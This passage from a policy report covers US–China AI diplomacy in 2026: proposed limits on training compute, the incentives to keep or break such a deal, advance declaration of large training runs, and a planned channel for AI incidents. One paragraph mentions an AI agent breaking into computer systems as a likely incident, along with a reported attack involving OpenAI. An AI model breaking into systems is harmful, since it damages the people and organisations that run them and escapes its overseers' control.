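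Egypt has kept its treaty with Israel mainly because it would lose land and money by breaking it. The draft agreement would give China a similar reason to comply, because it allows chip sales between members by default, though sales of chipmaking machines would still need both governments' approval. China would have more to lose by cheating if the agreement let it buy chips better than the H200 for as long as it complied. This incentive may be weaker than it looks, because Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Chinese companies could already buy.

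It is harder to see what would keep the United States in the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their proposal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

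Whether an agreement lasts depends mainly on whether the two governments believe the first country to build much more powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage. If Washington believes this and expects to be first, it will see a limit as giving up that advantage. If it expects China to catch up within months, or fears losing control of the technology, a limit is easier to justify. That judgement could change with every new model, and a government that signed while it was behind might want to leave once it was ahead.

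Daley therefore considers a smaller bargain, in which both sides declare large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 100,000 chips 29 days, and the developer had to give 30 days' notice, the other government would have about two months to prepare before the run finished. The country that was ahead would not have to give up its lead, but if it expected to win outright, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

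### The US–China dialogue

US–China diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than either proposal. In 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Bessent said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

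The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they scheduled the next round for November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

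The announcement left out details the channel needs to be useful. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. US reporting requirements have a gap, since California's and New York's laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

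In a speech about the plans, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Five days later, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms on guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have reported a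 separate November round of the dialogue.

So far the United States and China have discussed incidents and military use, not limits on training. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao told the news agency AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24. That separation could help with an incident channel, but it would not be possible for a compute agreement, which would require counting and inspecting the same chips the export dispute is about.

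Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US–China relationship allows, VOA reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, less than a month before their trade truce expires.
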